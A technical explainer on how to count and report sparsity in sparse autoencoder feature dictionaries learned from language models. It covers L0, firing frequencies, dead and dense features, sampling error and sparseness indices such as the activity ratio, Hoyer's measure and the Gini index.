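# Measuring sparsity in the feature dictionaries learned from language models

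## Feature dictionaries and the two ways of counting sparsity

A feature dictionary is a large set of directions learned from a language model's internal activity. Researchers use it to rewrite that activity as a combination of a few recognizable parts. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each layer it holds a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers for each token, called the token's activation. Researchers usually learn a dictionary from these vectors with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild each activation from a few active units out of many. Each learned unit is called a feature, though many papers say "latent".

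"Sparse" can mean that few features fire on each token, or that each feature fires on few tokens. A dictionary can be sparse in one sense but much less so in the other. Papers usually report L0, which counts only how many features fire on each token.

### Why neurons seemed the wrong unit

A single neuron in a language model can respond to unrelated kinds of text, which complicates the obvious approach of studying the model neuron by neuron. Neurons are the individual units of the model's MLP layers, which transform each token's vector on its own. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) found a neuron in a small one-layer model that fired on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and they call a unit monosemantic if it responds to one coherent concept.

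The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction across many neurons. Each neuron therefore takes part in several concepts. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the number of active features as far smaller than the number of neurons, which is in turn far smaller than the total number of features. If there are more features than neurons, the pigeonhole principle rules out a separate neuron for each feature.

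*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed the effect in a small network trained to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. The researchers generated the data from these features, so they knew the true features, which nobody knows for a real language model. They varied how often each feature was present. When features were present most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the network represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent from 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

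The pentagon works only because the features are rarely present. Five directions in a plane cannot all be perpendicular, so a feature that is present also produces a faint signal along its neighbors' directions. A nonlinearity can filter out a faint signal, but when several features are present together, their interference adds up, and the resulting vector may fit more than one combination of features. Larger spaces can hold more features with little interference, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions n, even though only n directions can be exactly perpendicular.

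In 2026 several groups disputed how well this picture fits the neurons of current models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each forward pass of a Qwen model, and its language-modeling loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of the model's neurons had one dominant function, though some were polysemantic. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimates that in another Qwen model, roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, taken separately) have one main job. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron adds to the output instead of what makes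 it fire, and found that it added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases.

These results weaken the original case for dictionaries, but only for MLP neurons. Many SAEs decompose the residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output. Elhage and colleagues explain that its axes are not special in the way that neurons are, so we have no reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition-like compression in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. The counting described below also works for neurons, once we decide how strong an activation must be to count as firing.

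### How an SAE encodes and decodes an activation

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, write the standard SAE as two equations, one for the encoder and one for the decoder:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\right)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

Here $x$ is the model's activation on one token, a vector of $d$ numbers, and $z$ contains the activations of the $m$ features, with $m$ usually several times $d$. The encoder first subtracts a bias from $x$. For each feature, it then takes a weighted sum of the result, adds that feature's offset, and replaces a negative total with zero (the ReLU function). The decoder multiplies each feature's activation by that feature's direction, a column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, then sums the products and adds the bias back. Training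 adjusts the weights until $\hat{x}$ is close to $x$. In the dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, $d$ was 512 and $m$ was 4,096.

Reconstruction alone would not give a useful dictionary. Without some pressure toward sparsity, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, point out, an SAE could rebuild its input without separating any meaningful features. So every design includes a rule that holds down L0, the number of features active on a token. Four rules are common:

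- ReLU with an L1 penalty adds to the training loss a multiple $\lambda$ of the sum of the feature activations, which pushes weak activations to zero.
- TopK keeps the $k$ largest values on each token and sets the rest to zero.
- BatchTopK keeps the $n \times k$ largest values across a whole batch of $n$ tokens, so a token may have more or fewer than $k$ active features.
- JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold and zeroes any value below it, with a penalty on L0 during training.

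Only TopK caps L0 at $k$ for every token, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the constraint as at most $k$ in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Gao and colleagues found that the $k$ largest values are almost always positive for reasonable choices of $k$, so in practice L0 usually equals $k$.

BatchTopK fixes the average number of active features per token, and only during training. At inference it uses a single global threshold, so a token's features do not depend on the other tokens in its batch. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, plotted the resulting L0 per token for one SAE and found one active feature on some tokens and more than 80 on others. A peak at the low end came from the beginning-of-sequence token, whose activation carries little information.

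With an L1 penalty or JumpReLU, the experimenter controls L0 only indirectly, by setting a penalty weight, so reaching a target L0 usually takes several training runs. The L1 penalty is used in place of L0 because a sum of activations provides a usable gradient for training, while a count of nonzero entries does not. However, it also shrinks the activations of features that are clearly present.

### The activation table

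Suppose an SAE has processed $N$ tokens. Write its feature activations in a table with one row for each token and one column for each feature. Counting the nonzero entries along a row gives that token's L0. Counting them down a column and dividing by $N$ gives the feature's firing frequency, which Bricken and colleagues call its density. Here is an invented table with four tokens and five features:

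| | F1 | F2 | F3 | F4 | F5 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Token 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Token 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Token 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Firing frequency | 100% | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0% | |

Real tables are far wider and mostly zeros. An SAE relies on the assumption, described in *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026), that a dataset spans many concepts while a single sentence or image contains very few. Bricken and colleagues examined a feature that fires on Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of their training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, so the feature cannot have fired on much more than 0.16% of tokens (0.13 divided by 0.81). It would presumably fire far more often on a corpus of Arabic newspapers.

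In the small table the four L0 values average 2, and the five firing frequencies add up to 200%, or 2. The two figures always agree. Let $a_{tj}$ be 1 if feature $j$ fires on token $t$ and 0 otherwise. Then the L0 of token $t$ is $\sum_j a_{tj}$, the firing frequency of feature $j$ is $p_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t a_{tj}$, and

$$\text{mean L0} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_{tj} = \sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} a_{tj} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} p_j.$$

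Both sides count the same firings, one row by row and the other column by column. The identity holds for any model and SAE, provided both sides use the same tokens and the same definition of "active", and silent features are included with a frequency of zero. The mean firing frequency is therefore mean L0 divided by $m$, the number of features.

One of the settings that Bussmann and colleagues used on Gemma 2 2B had 16,384 features and a mean L0 of 64, which gives a mean firing frequency of 64/16,384, or 0.39%. Their dictionaries for GPT-2 Small ranged from 3,072 to 24,576 features. With 32 active features per token, the mean frequency must fall from about 1.04% to 0.13% across that range, whatever the features represent. A lower mean frequency in a larger dictionary is therefore not evidence that its features are more specific.

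### What one L0 figure leaves open

The identity ties only the averages. The eight firings in the small table can move between columns without changing any token's L0, or between rows without changing any feature's frequency:

| Arrangement of the eight firings | Firing frequencies, F1 to F5 | L0, tokens 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| As in the table above | 100%, 25%, 25%, 50%, 0% | 1, 2, 3, 2 |
| Moved between columns | 50%, 50%, 50%, 25%, 25% | 1, 2, 3, 2 |
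| Moved between rows | 100%, 25%, 25%, 50%, 0% | 4, 2, 1, 1 |

Mean L0 is 2 in all three. Full-size dictionaries with the same L0 can differ much more. With 16,384 features and an L0 of exactly 64 on every token, every feature might fire on 0.39% of tokens, or the same 64 features might fire on every token while the other 16,320 never fire. TopK permits both because it constrains each row but no column. A usable description of a dictionary therefore needs its sparsity profile, which consists of the distribution of firing frequencies over features and the distribution of L0 over tokens.

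Neuroscientists studying vision had met the same ambiguity, and by 2001 they had separate names for the two kinds of sparseness. Lifetime sparseness is how concentrated one neuron's activity is on a few stimuli, and population sparseness is how concentrated the response to one stimulus is in a few neurons. For a dictionary, lifetime sparseness describes one feature's activations across inputs (a column), and population sparseness describes one input's activations across features (a row).

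Both terms reflect how strongly features fire as well as how often. On token 3, three features are active, but F3 supplies 4 of the 6 units of activity, so its dominance (its share of the total activation on that input) is two thirds. A common index of concentration is the activity ratio, also called the Treves–Rolls quantity, which is the squared mean activation divided by the mean squared activation. It is low when a few entries account for most of the activity. For the row of token 3 it is 1.44/3.6, or 0.4, although 60% of the features are active. For the column of F2, which fires once, it is 0.25. This equals the firing frequency, as it does for any feature that always fires at the same strength.

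Sparsity in both directions does not guarantee a useful dictionary. Gao and colleagues describe the limiting case, an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature per token. It could reconstruct every activation perfectly by filling the space densely with features, but those features would have no structure worth studying. Researchers therefore also ask whether features are monosemantic and whether they are faithful, meaning they reflect what the model computes. To test faithfulness, they replace the original activation with the reconstruction, or change single features, and measure the effect on the model's output.

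### Dead and dense features

A dead feature is one that does not fire in a stated number of tokens, and a dense feature is one that fires on more than a stated share of tokens, often 10%. In the small table, F5 would be dead and the other four features dense, but four tokens are too few to judge.

Gao and colleagues count a feature as dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens. Barez and colleagues give a firing frequency below 0.01% as an example cut-off, so a feature could fire 900 times in those 10 million tokens and still count as dead. They add that the threshold should adapt to the setting, and the identity gives a reason. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE has 16 million features, so it would need a mean L0 of about 1,600 for its average feature to fire on 0.01% of tokens. Barez and colleagues say the commonly reported values of $k$ are between 32 and 150. At those values, most features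 in a dictionary of that size would count as dead under the 0.01% rule, even if every one of them fired occasionally.

The identity limits how many features can be dense. With a mean L0 of 64, fewer than 640 features can fire on more than 10% of tokens, because 640 features at 10% would already account for every firing. That is at most 3.9% of a dictionary of 16,384. The limit disappears when L0 is large relative to the dictionary. Gao and colleagues also trained an SAE with 2,048 features and $k$ set to 512, and found that many of its features fired extremely densely. With 512 features active on each token, the average firing frequency is 25%, so many dense features were unavoidable at that setting.

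## Collecting firing counts: sample, threshold and error

Researchers estimate a feature's firing frequency from a finite sample of text. The estimate changes with the corpus, the token positions counted, and the rule for calling a feature active. These choices therefore affect whether a feature counts as dead or dense.

### Choosing the text and the positions

Firing counts are usually collected on held-out text from the SAE's training distribution. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) uses such text for most of its tests on a public release of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. The resulting frequencies describe how the dictionary behaves on text like its training data, so a study of chat transcripts or source code needs its own count.

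Text length also matters. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained 256 SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B, using sequences of 1,024 tokens. When they ran the SAEs on documents of 8,192 tokens, L0 rose from 50 to 55.

Next, the experimenter decides which positions to leave out. Both teams excluded the markers that open and close a text, and Lieberum and colleagues also excluded padding. The first position occurs in every sequence and often has far larger activations than other positions. Bussmann and colleagues used sequences of at most 128 tokens. If the opening marker were counted, a feature that fired on every opening marker and nowhere else would have a frequency of at least 0.78%, twice the 0.39% average in their Gemma dictionary with 64 active features. In sequences of 1,024 tokens, its frequency would be about 0.1%.

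Chat models add fixed text around each message. When Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs on a chat model, they left out the prefix before the user's message because its tokens have much larger activations and are the same in every document. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) studied a model that reads each X-ray as 1,369 tokens, with an average of 3,358 tokens per sample. They dropped the template text and kept only the last token of each image, which left about 219 tokens per sample. Without that filter, image tokens would have made up a large part of every count.

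### Fixing what counts as firing

The simplest rule is to count a feature as active whenever its activation is above zero. Bussmann and colleagues use this rule, and so does *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark with synthetic data. An experimenter might prefer a small positive cut-off, such as 0.00001, to ignore activations too weak to matter.

The two rules can give different counts for a ReLU SAE, because ReLU lets through any positive value, however small. A feature with activations of 2, 0.000004 and 0 on three tokens fires twice under the first rule and once under the second. For a JumpReLU SAE, the counts agree as long as every learned threshold is above the second rule's cut-off of 0.00001, since no activation can then fall between zero and the cut-off. Lieberum and colleagues start their thresholds at 0.001.

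A threshold of zero also doesn't depend on the scale of the activations. If we double a feature's encoder weights and offset and halve its decoder direction, the reconstruction stays the same but the activations double. A cut-off of 0.00001 is then half as strict as before. Such rescaling is routine. For example, He et al. set every decoder direction to unit length after training and adjust the encoder to match.

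Numerical precision can also move a value across the threshold. Lieberum and colleagues ran the model and the SAE at 16 bits instead of 32 and found a negligible effect on the trade-off between L0 and language-modeling loss. But both measures are averages, so a rare feature that fires only weakly could still gain or lose much of its count.

Under BatchTopK's training rule, the same activation can count as a firing in one batch and not in another. Suppose $k$ is 1 and a batch has two tokens, so the rule keeps the two largest activations in the batch. The first token's largest activation is 3. If the second token has activations of 5 and 4, the rule keeps those two and the first token has no active feature. If the second token has activations of 2 and 1, the rule keeps the 3.

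The experimenter should therefore count with the rule that the SAE uses at inference. Bussmann and colleagues set their global threshold by averaging the smallest surviving activation over several batches. Mean L0 under this threshold may differ from $k$, so it still needs to be measured. *MetaSAEs* (2026) sets a separate threshold for each feature, using 5 million tokens to find the value at which the feature fires about as often as it did under BatchTopK. It then counts firings over 35 million tokens.

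Plain TopK has a milder form of the same problem, because a feature can fail to fire on a token only because other features are stronger there. He and colleagues avoid this by converting their TopK SAEs to a fixed threshold after training. Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of such a switch in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*. At an L0 of 64, the share of variance that a TopK SAE explained fell from 0.858 to 0.851, while the share for a BatchTopK SAE barely changed. Changing $k$ after training has a clearer effect on the counts. When they ran SAEs trained with $k$ = 128 at 64 and 32, more features fired less than once per 100,000 tokens.

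### Counting tokens or documents

Some studies count a feature once per document, sentence or utterance if it fires anywhere in it. The resulting frequencies can be far higher than token frequencies. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 documents of 1,024 tokens, and a feature fires on 1,024 of the roughly one million tokens, or 0.1%. If all the firings fall in one document, its document frequency is also 0.1%. If they fall independently across the corpus, the document frequency is

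$$1-(1-0.001)^{1024} \approx 64\%.$$

If every document has at least one, it is 100%.

Counting by document can work better when the concept belongs to a whole passage. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) looked for features linked to emotion in a speech model. They counted by utterance, reasoning that emotion usually lasts through an utterance while single tokens are noisy. Features chosen this way matched all three target emotions better than features chosen by token counts.

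However, the method favors units with more chances to fire. *Many Are My Names* (2026) studies features at particular tokens in chat samples. Some of those tokens occur once per sample, but "you" and "I" can occur several times, in which case the paper keeps only the highest activation. It notes that a feature reaches a higher density in samples where the token repeats.

Requiring a feature to fire in a minimum number of sequences can also exclude ordinary features. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) tests only features that fire in at least 80 sequences. Its typical sample has 1,600 sequences of 16 tokens, so the minimum is 5% of sequences. A feature that fires independently on each token would need to fire on about 0.32% of tokens to reach that. Some of the paper's SAEs have 65,536 features and a $k$ of 50, so their features fire on 0.08% of tokens on average, and an average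 feature in them would probably not qualify.

Firing frequencies measured per token sum to mean L0. Document frequencies instead sum to the average number of different features that fire in a document, which is usually much larger.

### Streaming the tokens

The full activation table is too large to store, with about 168 billion entries for 16,384 features and 10.24 million tokens. Instead, the experimenter runs the tokens through the model and the SAE in batches, updates a few running totals, and discards the activations. Zhang and Wang collect sums and counts this way, which takes two to three minutes for an SAE of typical size. Memory use grows with the number of features but not with the number of tokens.

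| Running total | What it gives |
|---|---|
| Number of tokens, $N$, and number of documents | The denominators |
| Firings of each feature, $c_j$ | Firing frequency, $c_j/N$ |
| Sum of each feature's activations, $s_j$ | Mean activation, $s_j/N$, and mean when active, $s_j/c_j$ |
| Sum of squared activations, $q_j$ | Activity ratio, $s_j^2/(N q_j)$ |
| Documents in which each feature fires | Document frequency |
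| Number of tokens at each value of L0 | Distribution of L0 |

The firing counts should be 64-bit integers. A 32-bit floating-point counter that goes up by one at a time stops at 16,777,216, but a feature that fires on 20% of 100 million tokens fires 20 million times. The code can be checked by adding up the firing counts, which must equal the total number of firings in the L0 histogram.

Measures of population sparseness are computed from each token's activations together, which cannot be recovered from column totals. The program therefore has to compute these measures before it discards the batch, as Zhang and Wang do for dominance.

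The L0 histogram should include a bar for zero, because the mean can look normal even when no feature fires on some tokens. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) tracks the share of inputs with no active feature separately from L0, as well as the features that have not fired in the last 10 million token occurrences. At the checkpoints selected for that study, every validation input had at least one active feature.

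### Sampling error for rare features

A feature that never fires in the sample may still fire elsewhere. If its true frequency is $p$ and the $N$ tokens are independent, the chance of seeing no firing at all is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}.$$

A feature that fires on one token in 10 million has an $e^{-1}$, or 37%, chance of never firing in a sample of 10 million tokens. If a dictionary had 1,000 such features, about 370 of them would look dead in that sample.

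The same formula gives an upper limit on how often a silent feature might fire. Setting $e^{-pN}$ to 0.05 gives $p = 2.996/N$, so a feature that never fires in $N$ independent tokens has a frequency of at most about $3/N$, with 95% confidence. The limit is 3 in 10 million after 10 million tokens, but 3 in 100,000 after 100,000 tokens, and a feature at that higher frequency would fire about 300 times in 10 million tokens.

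*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) defends a sample of 100,000 tokens by showing that the share of silent features levels off at about that size. Most of the paper's dictionaries had 8,192 features with 64 active per token, so the average feature would fire about 780 times in such a sample. The argument does not extend to much larger dictionaries. With 16 million features and the same L0, the average feature would fire 0.4 times in 100,000 tokens. Even if all the features fired equally often, two thirds would be silent.

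The formula that Simon and colleagues derive for the share of features that ReLU holds at zero before training starts also depends on the sample size. For a layer whose mean activation is twice the size of its variation between tokens, the formula gives 1.7% with 100,000 samples and 0.5% with 10 million.

Frequency estimates for features that do fire also have sampling error. For a rare feature with $c$ firings, the relative standard error is about $1/\sqrt{c}$, which is 10% for 100 firings and 26% for 15. Requiring a minimum number of firings therefore reduces the relative error, but it also changes which features a study describes. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) includes only features with at least 15 activating text samples in 2 million tokens. This threshold and a second filter, which removes features that fail to fire on shortened versions of their own examples,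 together excluded 51% of the features in Gemma Scope SAEs with 65,000 features and 79% in those with a million.

These calculations assume independent tokens, and tokens from the same document are not independent. He and colleagues note that activations at different positions in a document tend to be highly correlated. A feature for a rare disease may fire 40 times in one article and nowhere else in the corpus. Survey statisticians approximate the loss with an effective sample size,

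$$N_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(T-1)\rho},$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens per document and $\rho$ is the correlation between a feature's firings on two tokens of the same document. With 10,000 documents of 1,024 tokens and a correlation of only 0.01, the 10.24 million tokens are worth about 0.9 million independent ones.

The correlation is unknown for a feature that never fired, so the safest bound uses documents rather than tokens. If a feature doesn't fire in any of 10,000 independent documents, we can say with 95% confidence that it appears in at most about 0.03% of documents. If it fired on every token of the documents it appeared in, its token frequency could also be as high as 0.03%, about a thousand times the bound for independent tokens. Few features behave like that, but the bound depends heavily on whether tokens are assumed to be independent.

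It therefore helps to sample more documents and take fewer tokens from each. Bouzid and colleagues drew their examples from 500,000 randomly selected tokens in a training set of 158,555 samples, or about three tokens per sample. One check on the frequencies is to compute them separately on two halves of the data, as *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does. The split should keep each document whole, because otherwise both halves contain the same bursts of firing and agree too closely.

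### Plotting the frequencies

Firing frequencies range over several orders of magnitude, so a histogram needs a logarithmic axis. *SynthSAEBench* has 16,384 true features with known firing frequencies. Their base firing probabilities run from 40% down to 0.05%, and the mean L0 is 34. Because the frequencies add up to the mean L0, at most 3,400 features can fire on 1% of inputs or more. On a linear axis with bars one percentage point wide, at least 79% of the features would fall into the first bar.

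In a learned dictionary, that bar would also contain the dead features, so a feature that never fires would look the same as one that fires once in a million tokens or once in 200. A linear axis also hides the effect of dictionary size. Lieberum and colleagues plotted frequencies over 20,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, for SAEs with about 16,000 to 524,000 features. On their logarithmic axis, most features shift toward lower frequencies as the dictionary grows, but a separate cluster of very frequent features remains. At an L0 of about 50, the mean frequency falls from 0.31% to 0.01% across that range, and both values would fall in the first bar of a linear axis.

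The plot is a histogram of $\log_{10}(c_j/N)$ for features that fired at least once, with bars of equal width on the log scale. Features that did not fire in the sample have a frequency of zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Some plots add a tiny constant to every frequency, which puts all of these features in a spike whose position depends only on the constant. A separate bar labeled "no firings in $N$ tokens" is clearer.

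The lowest possible values, at the left end of the plot, are $1/N$, $2/N$ and $3/N$. The first two are 0.3 apart on the logarithmic scale, so bars narrower than that leave gaps that have nothing to do with the SAE. A larger sample extends the plot to the left, so two histograms are comparable only if they use the same $N$.

A logarithmic histogram gives every feature equal weight, so it doesn't show how much each frequency range contributes to L0. One feature that fires on 10% of tokens contributes as much as 10,000 features that each fire on 0.001%. A second histogram that weights each feature by how often it fires shows these contributions.

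### Comparing published cut-offs

Published shares of dead and dense features are calculated from very different samples, using very different rules. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) call a feature dead if it fires on fewer than one in 10 million tokens. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) study only dense features, which fire on many tokens.

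| Study | Tokens behind the count | Dead or nearly dead | Dense or very frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 10 million | No firing | – |
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues | About 10.2 million | Below 0.00001% | Above 10%, and above 1% |
| He and colleagues | 100,000 for inactive features | No firing | Above 10% |
| Simon and colleagues | 100,000 (256,000 during training) | No firing | – |
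| Balagansky and colleagues | – | Below 0.001% | – |
| Sun and colleagues | 100 million for their own SAEs | – | Above 10% |

A feature that fires on one token in 200,000 should fire about 50 times in 10 million tokens, so Gao and colleagues would almost certainly count it as alive. Balagansky and colleagues would call it "almost dead". In a sample of 100,000 tokens, it has a 61% chance of never firing. Gao and colleagues report that 7% of the features in their 16-million-feature SAE were dead, while He and colleagues regard about 10% inactive as satisfactory. We can't tell from these figures which dictionaries waste more of their features, because He and colleagues' sample is a hundred times smaller.

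The rule in *Jumping Ahead* also counts a feature as dead if it fires only once, because one firing in a sample of 10.2 million tokens gives a frequency just under the cut-off of one in 10 million. A feature whose true frequency is twice the cut-off has a 39% chance of firing no more than once and being wrongly counted as dead.

Sampling error hardly affects dense features. For a feature that fires on 10% of tokens, 100,000 independent tokens give a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points. The main difficulty is that the percentage of dense features depends on dictionary size. He et al. aim to keep features that fire on more than 10% of tokens to less than 2% of the dictionary. But at an L0 of 50, at most 500 features can fire that often. That is 1.5% of their smaller dictionaries of 32,768 features, so those SAEs would meet the target however badly training had gone. Rajamanoharan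 et al. report that fewer than 0.06% of features exceed 10%, in dictionaries about four times as large. The count, at most about 79 here, is easier to compare across dictionaries than the percentage.

The corpus can still shift these numbers. Sun and colleagues counted firings for their own SAEs on C4, a collection of web text, but took the frequencies for Gemma Scope from Neuronpedia, a public site with data on SAE features. A feature near the 10% line could be dense in one source but not in the other. If researchers published each feature's raw count, the number of tokens and documents, and the excluded positions, readers could apply the same cut-off to every dictionary.

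## Choosing a sparseness index

Firing frequency and L0 count a barely active feature the same as a strongly active one. A sparseness index also uses activation strengths, so it measures how concentrated the activity in a row or column of the activation table is in a few entries. Several indices are in common use, and they can rank the same two features in opposite orders.

### Formulas and ranges

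Let $r_1, \dots, r_n$ be nonnegative activations, at least one of which is positive. Every formula below applies both to a column, which holds one feature's activations on $n$ tokens, and to a row, which holds the activations of $n$ features on one token.

The activity ratio, the squared mean divided by the mean square, simplifies to

$$a = \frac{\left(\sum_i r_i\right)^2}{n\sum_i r_i^2}.$$

It runs from $1/n$, when one entry has all the activity, to 1, when all entries are equal. Vinje and Gallant, who studied the visual cortex, reversed it and stretched it to run from 0 to 1:

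$$S = \frac{1-a}{1-1/n}.$$

Reilly, Goodwin and colleagues (2024), in *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis*, used this version to measure both lifetime and population sparseness in 46 neurons in the auditory cortex of mice. They calculated lifetime sparseness from one neuron's average firing rates across 519 mouse calls, and population sparseness from the rates of all 46 neurons during one call. With natural calls, the median was 0.43 for lifetime sparseness and 0.63 for population sparseness. For comparison, Berkes, White and Fiser note in *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex* that exponentially distributed firing rates give a value of 0.5 and that heavier tails give higher values.

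Kurtosis compares the fourth power of the deviations from the mean $\bar r$ with their squares:

$$K = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^2\right)^2} - 3.$$

Subtracting 3 gives a normal distribution a kurtosis of zero. The lowest possible value is then −2. The highest is $n^2/(n-1) - 6$, or about $n-5$, which occurs when only one of the $n$ entries is nonzero.

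Patrik Hoyer proposed another measure in 2004, in a paper on non-negative matrix factorization. It compares the sum of the entries with the square root of their summed squares:

$$H = \frac{\sqrt n - \sum_i r_i \big/ \sqrt{\sum_i r_i^2}}{\sqrt n - 1}.$$

The Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income, needs the values in ascending order, $r_{(1)} \le \dots \le r_{(n)}$:

$$G = \frac{2\sum_i i\, r_{(i)}}{n\sum_i r_i} - \frac{n+1}{n}.$$

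Zhang and Wang add a count that is easier to picture. They sort a token's activations from largest to smallest and find how many features they need to reach 75% or 95% of the total:

$$C_q = \min\left\{k : \text{the } k \text{ largest values sum to at least } q\% \text{ of } \sum_i r_i\right\}.$$

They average this count over inputs. Its purpose is to discount features that are technically active but contribute almost nothing.

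The table gives each index for token 3, whose five entries in the small activation table are 1, 0, 4, 1 and 0. It also includes the effective number of active units, $n \times a$.

| Index | Range | Sparser when | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity ratio, $a$ | $1/n$ to 1 | Lower | 0.40 |
| Vinje and Gallant's version, $S$ | 0 to 1 | Higher | 0.75 |
| Kurtosis, $K$ | −2 to about $n-5$ | Higher | −0.19 |
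| Hoyer's measure, $H$ | 0 to 1 | Higher | 0.66 |
| Gini index, $G$ | 0 to $1-1/n$ | Higher | 0.60 |
| Effective number, $na$ | 1 to $n$ | Lower | 2 |
| 75% count | 1 to $n$ | Lower | 2 |
| 95% count | 1 to $n$ | Lower | 3 |

A paper that uses one of these indices should say whether higher values mean a sparser or a denser code, because "sparsity" is used for both kinds of measure. In *Inferring response times of perceptual decisions with Poisson variational autoencoders*, Johnson, Krouglova and colleagues (2025) measured one learned code in two ways as they increased its size from 2 to 2,048 units. They report that sparsity rose on both measures, but Vinje and Gallant's version is higher for sparser codes, while the other measure, by its printed formula, is the percentage of units above a threshold, which is higher for denser codes.

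All the indices are undefined when every entry is zero. Berkes and colleagues therefore dropped time bins in which no neuron fired. In a dictionary, the indices are undefined for dead features and for tokens with an L0 of zero, so a study should report how many of each it left out.

The indices also differ in how much memory and computation they need. For columns, a program can compute the activity ratio, Vinje and Gallant's version, Hoyer's measure and the effective number from running totals of the activations and their squares. Kurtosis needs two more running totals, for the third and fourth powers. The Gini index and the 75% and 95% counts need sorted values. Sorting a row is quick because it has only a few dozen nonzero entries. To sort the columns, the program has to keep every nonzero activation, which means about 655 million numbers for 10.24 million tokens at an L0 of 64.

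### Three indices that carry the same information

The activity ratio, Hoyer's measure and the effective number look different but are transforms of one another. Squaring the sum and dividing by the sum of squares gives

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i r_i\right)^2}{\sum_i r_i^2} = na,$$

so the fraction inside Hoyer's measure is $\sqrt{na}$, and

$$H = \frac{\sqrt n - \sqrt{na}}{\sqrt n - 1} = \frac{1-\sqrt a}{1-1/\sqrt n}.$$

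For a fixed $n$, the three indices and Vinje and Gallant's version always rank codes in the same order, so agreement among the four rankings provides no more evidence than any one of them alone.

The activity ratio also has a simple link to firing frequency. Suppose a feature fires on a fraction $p$ of tokens. Let $\mu$ be the mean of its nonzero activations and $v$ their standard deviation divided by $\mu$. Over all tokens, its mean is $p\mu$ and its mean square is $p\mu^2(1+v^2)$, so

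$$a = \frac{p}{1+v^2}.$$

For an on/off feature, which always fires at the same strength, $v$ is 0 and the activity ratio equals the firing frequency, the share of tokens with an activation above zero. The ratio is lower than the firing frequency when the strength varies. A low ratio can therefore mean that the feature fires rarely, that its strength varies widely, or both, and you need the firing frequency to tell which.

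The same holds for a row, where the effective number cannot exceed L0. If 64 features are active at equal strength, the effective number is 64, the 75% count is 48 and the 95% count is 61. If their strengths follow an exponential distribution, these three figures fall to about 32, 25 and 45, while L0 stays at 64.

For rows, the effective number is easier to compare across dictionaries than the activity ratio. A token with 64 equally active features has an activity ratio of 0.0039 in a dictionary of 16,384 features and half that in a dictionary twice as large, but its effective number is 64 in both. For columns, the activity ratio is the better choice because the effective number grows with the sample size.

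Vinje and Gallant's version is awkward for dictionary columns because nearly every value is close to 1. An on/off feature that fires on one token in 1,000 scores about 0.999, and one that fires on one in 100,000 scores about 0.99999. Their activity ratios are two units apart on a base-10 logarithmic axis.

### A feature with a faint background

Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 on 100 tokens in a sample of 10,000, and 0 on the rest. Then suppose its activation on each of the other 9,900 tokens rises from 0 to 0.1.

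| Index | Silent elsewhere | Background of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens above zero | 1% | 100% |
| Share of tokens above 1 | 1% | 1% |
| Activity ratio | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| Vinje and Gallant's version | 0.990 | 0.961 |
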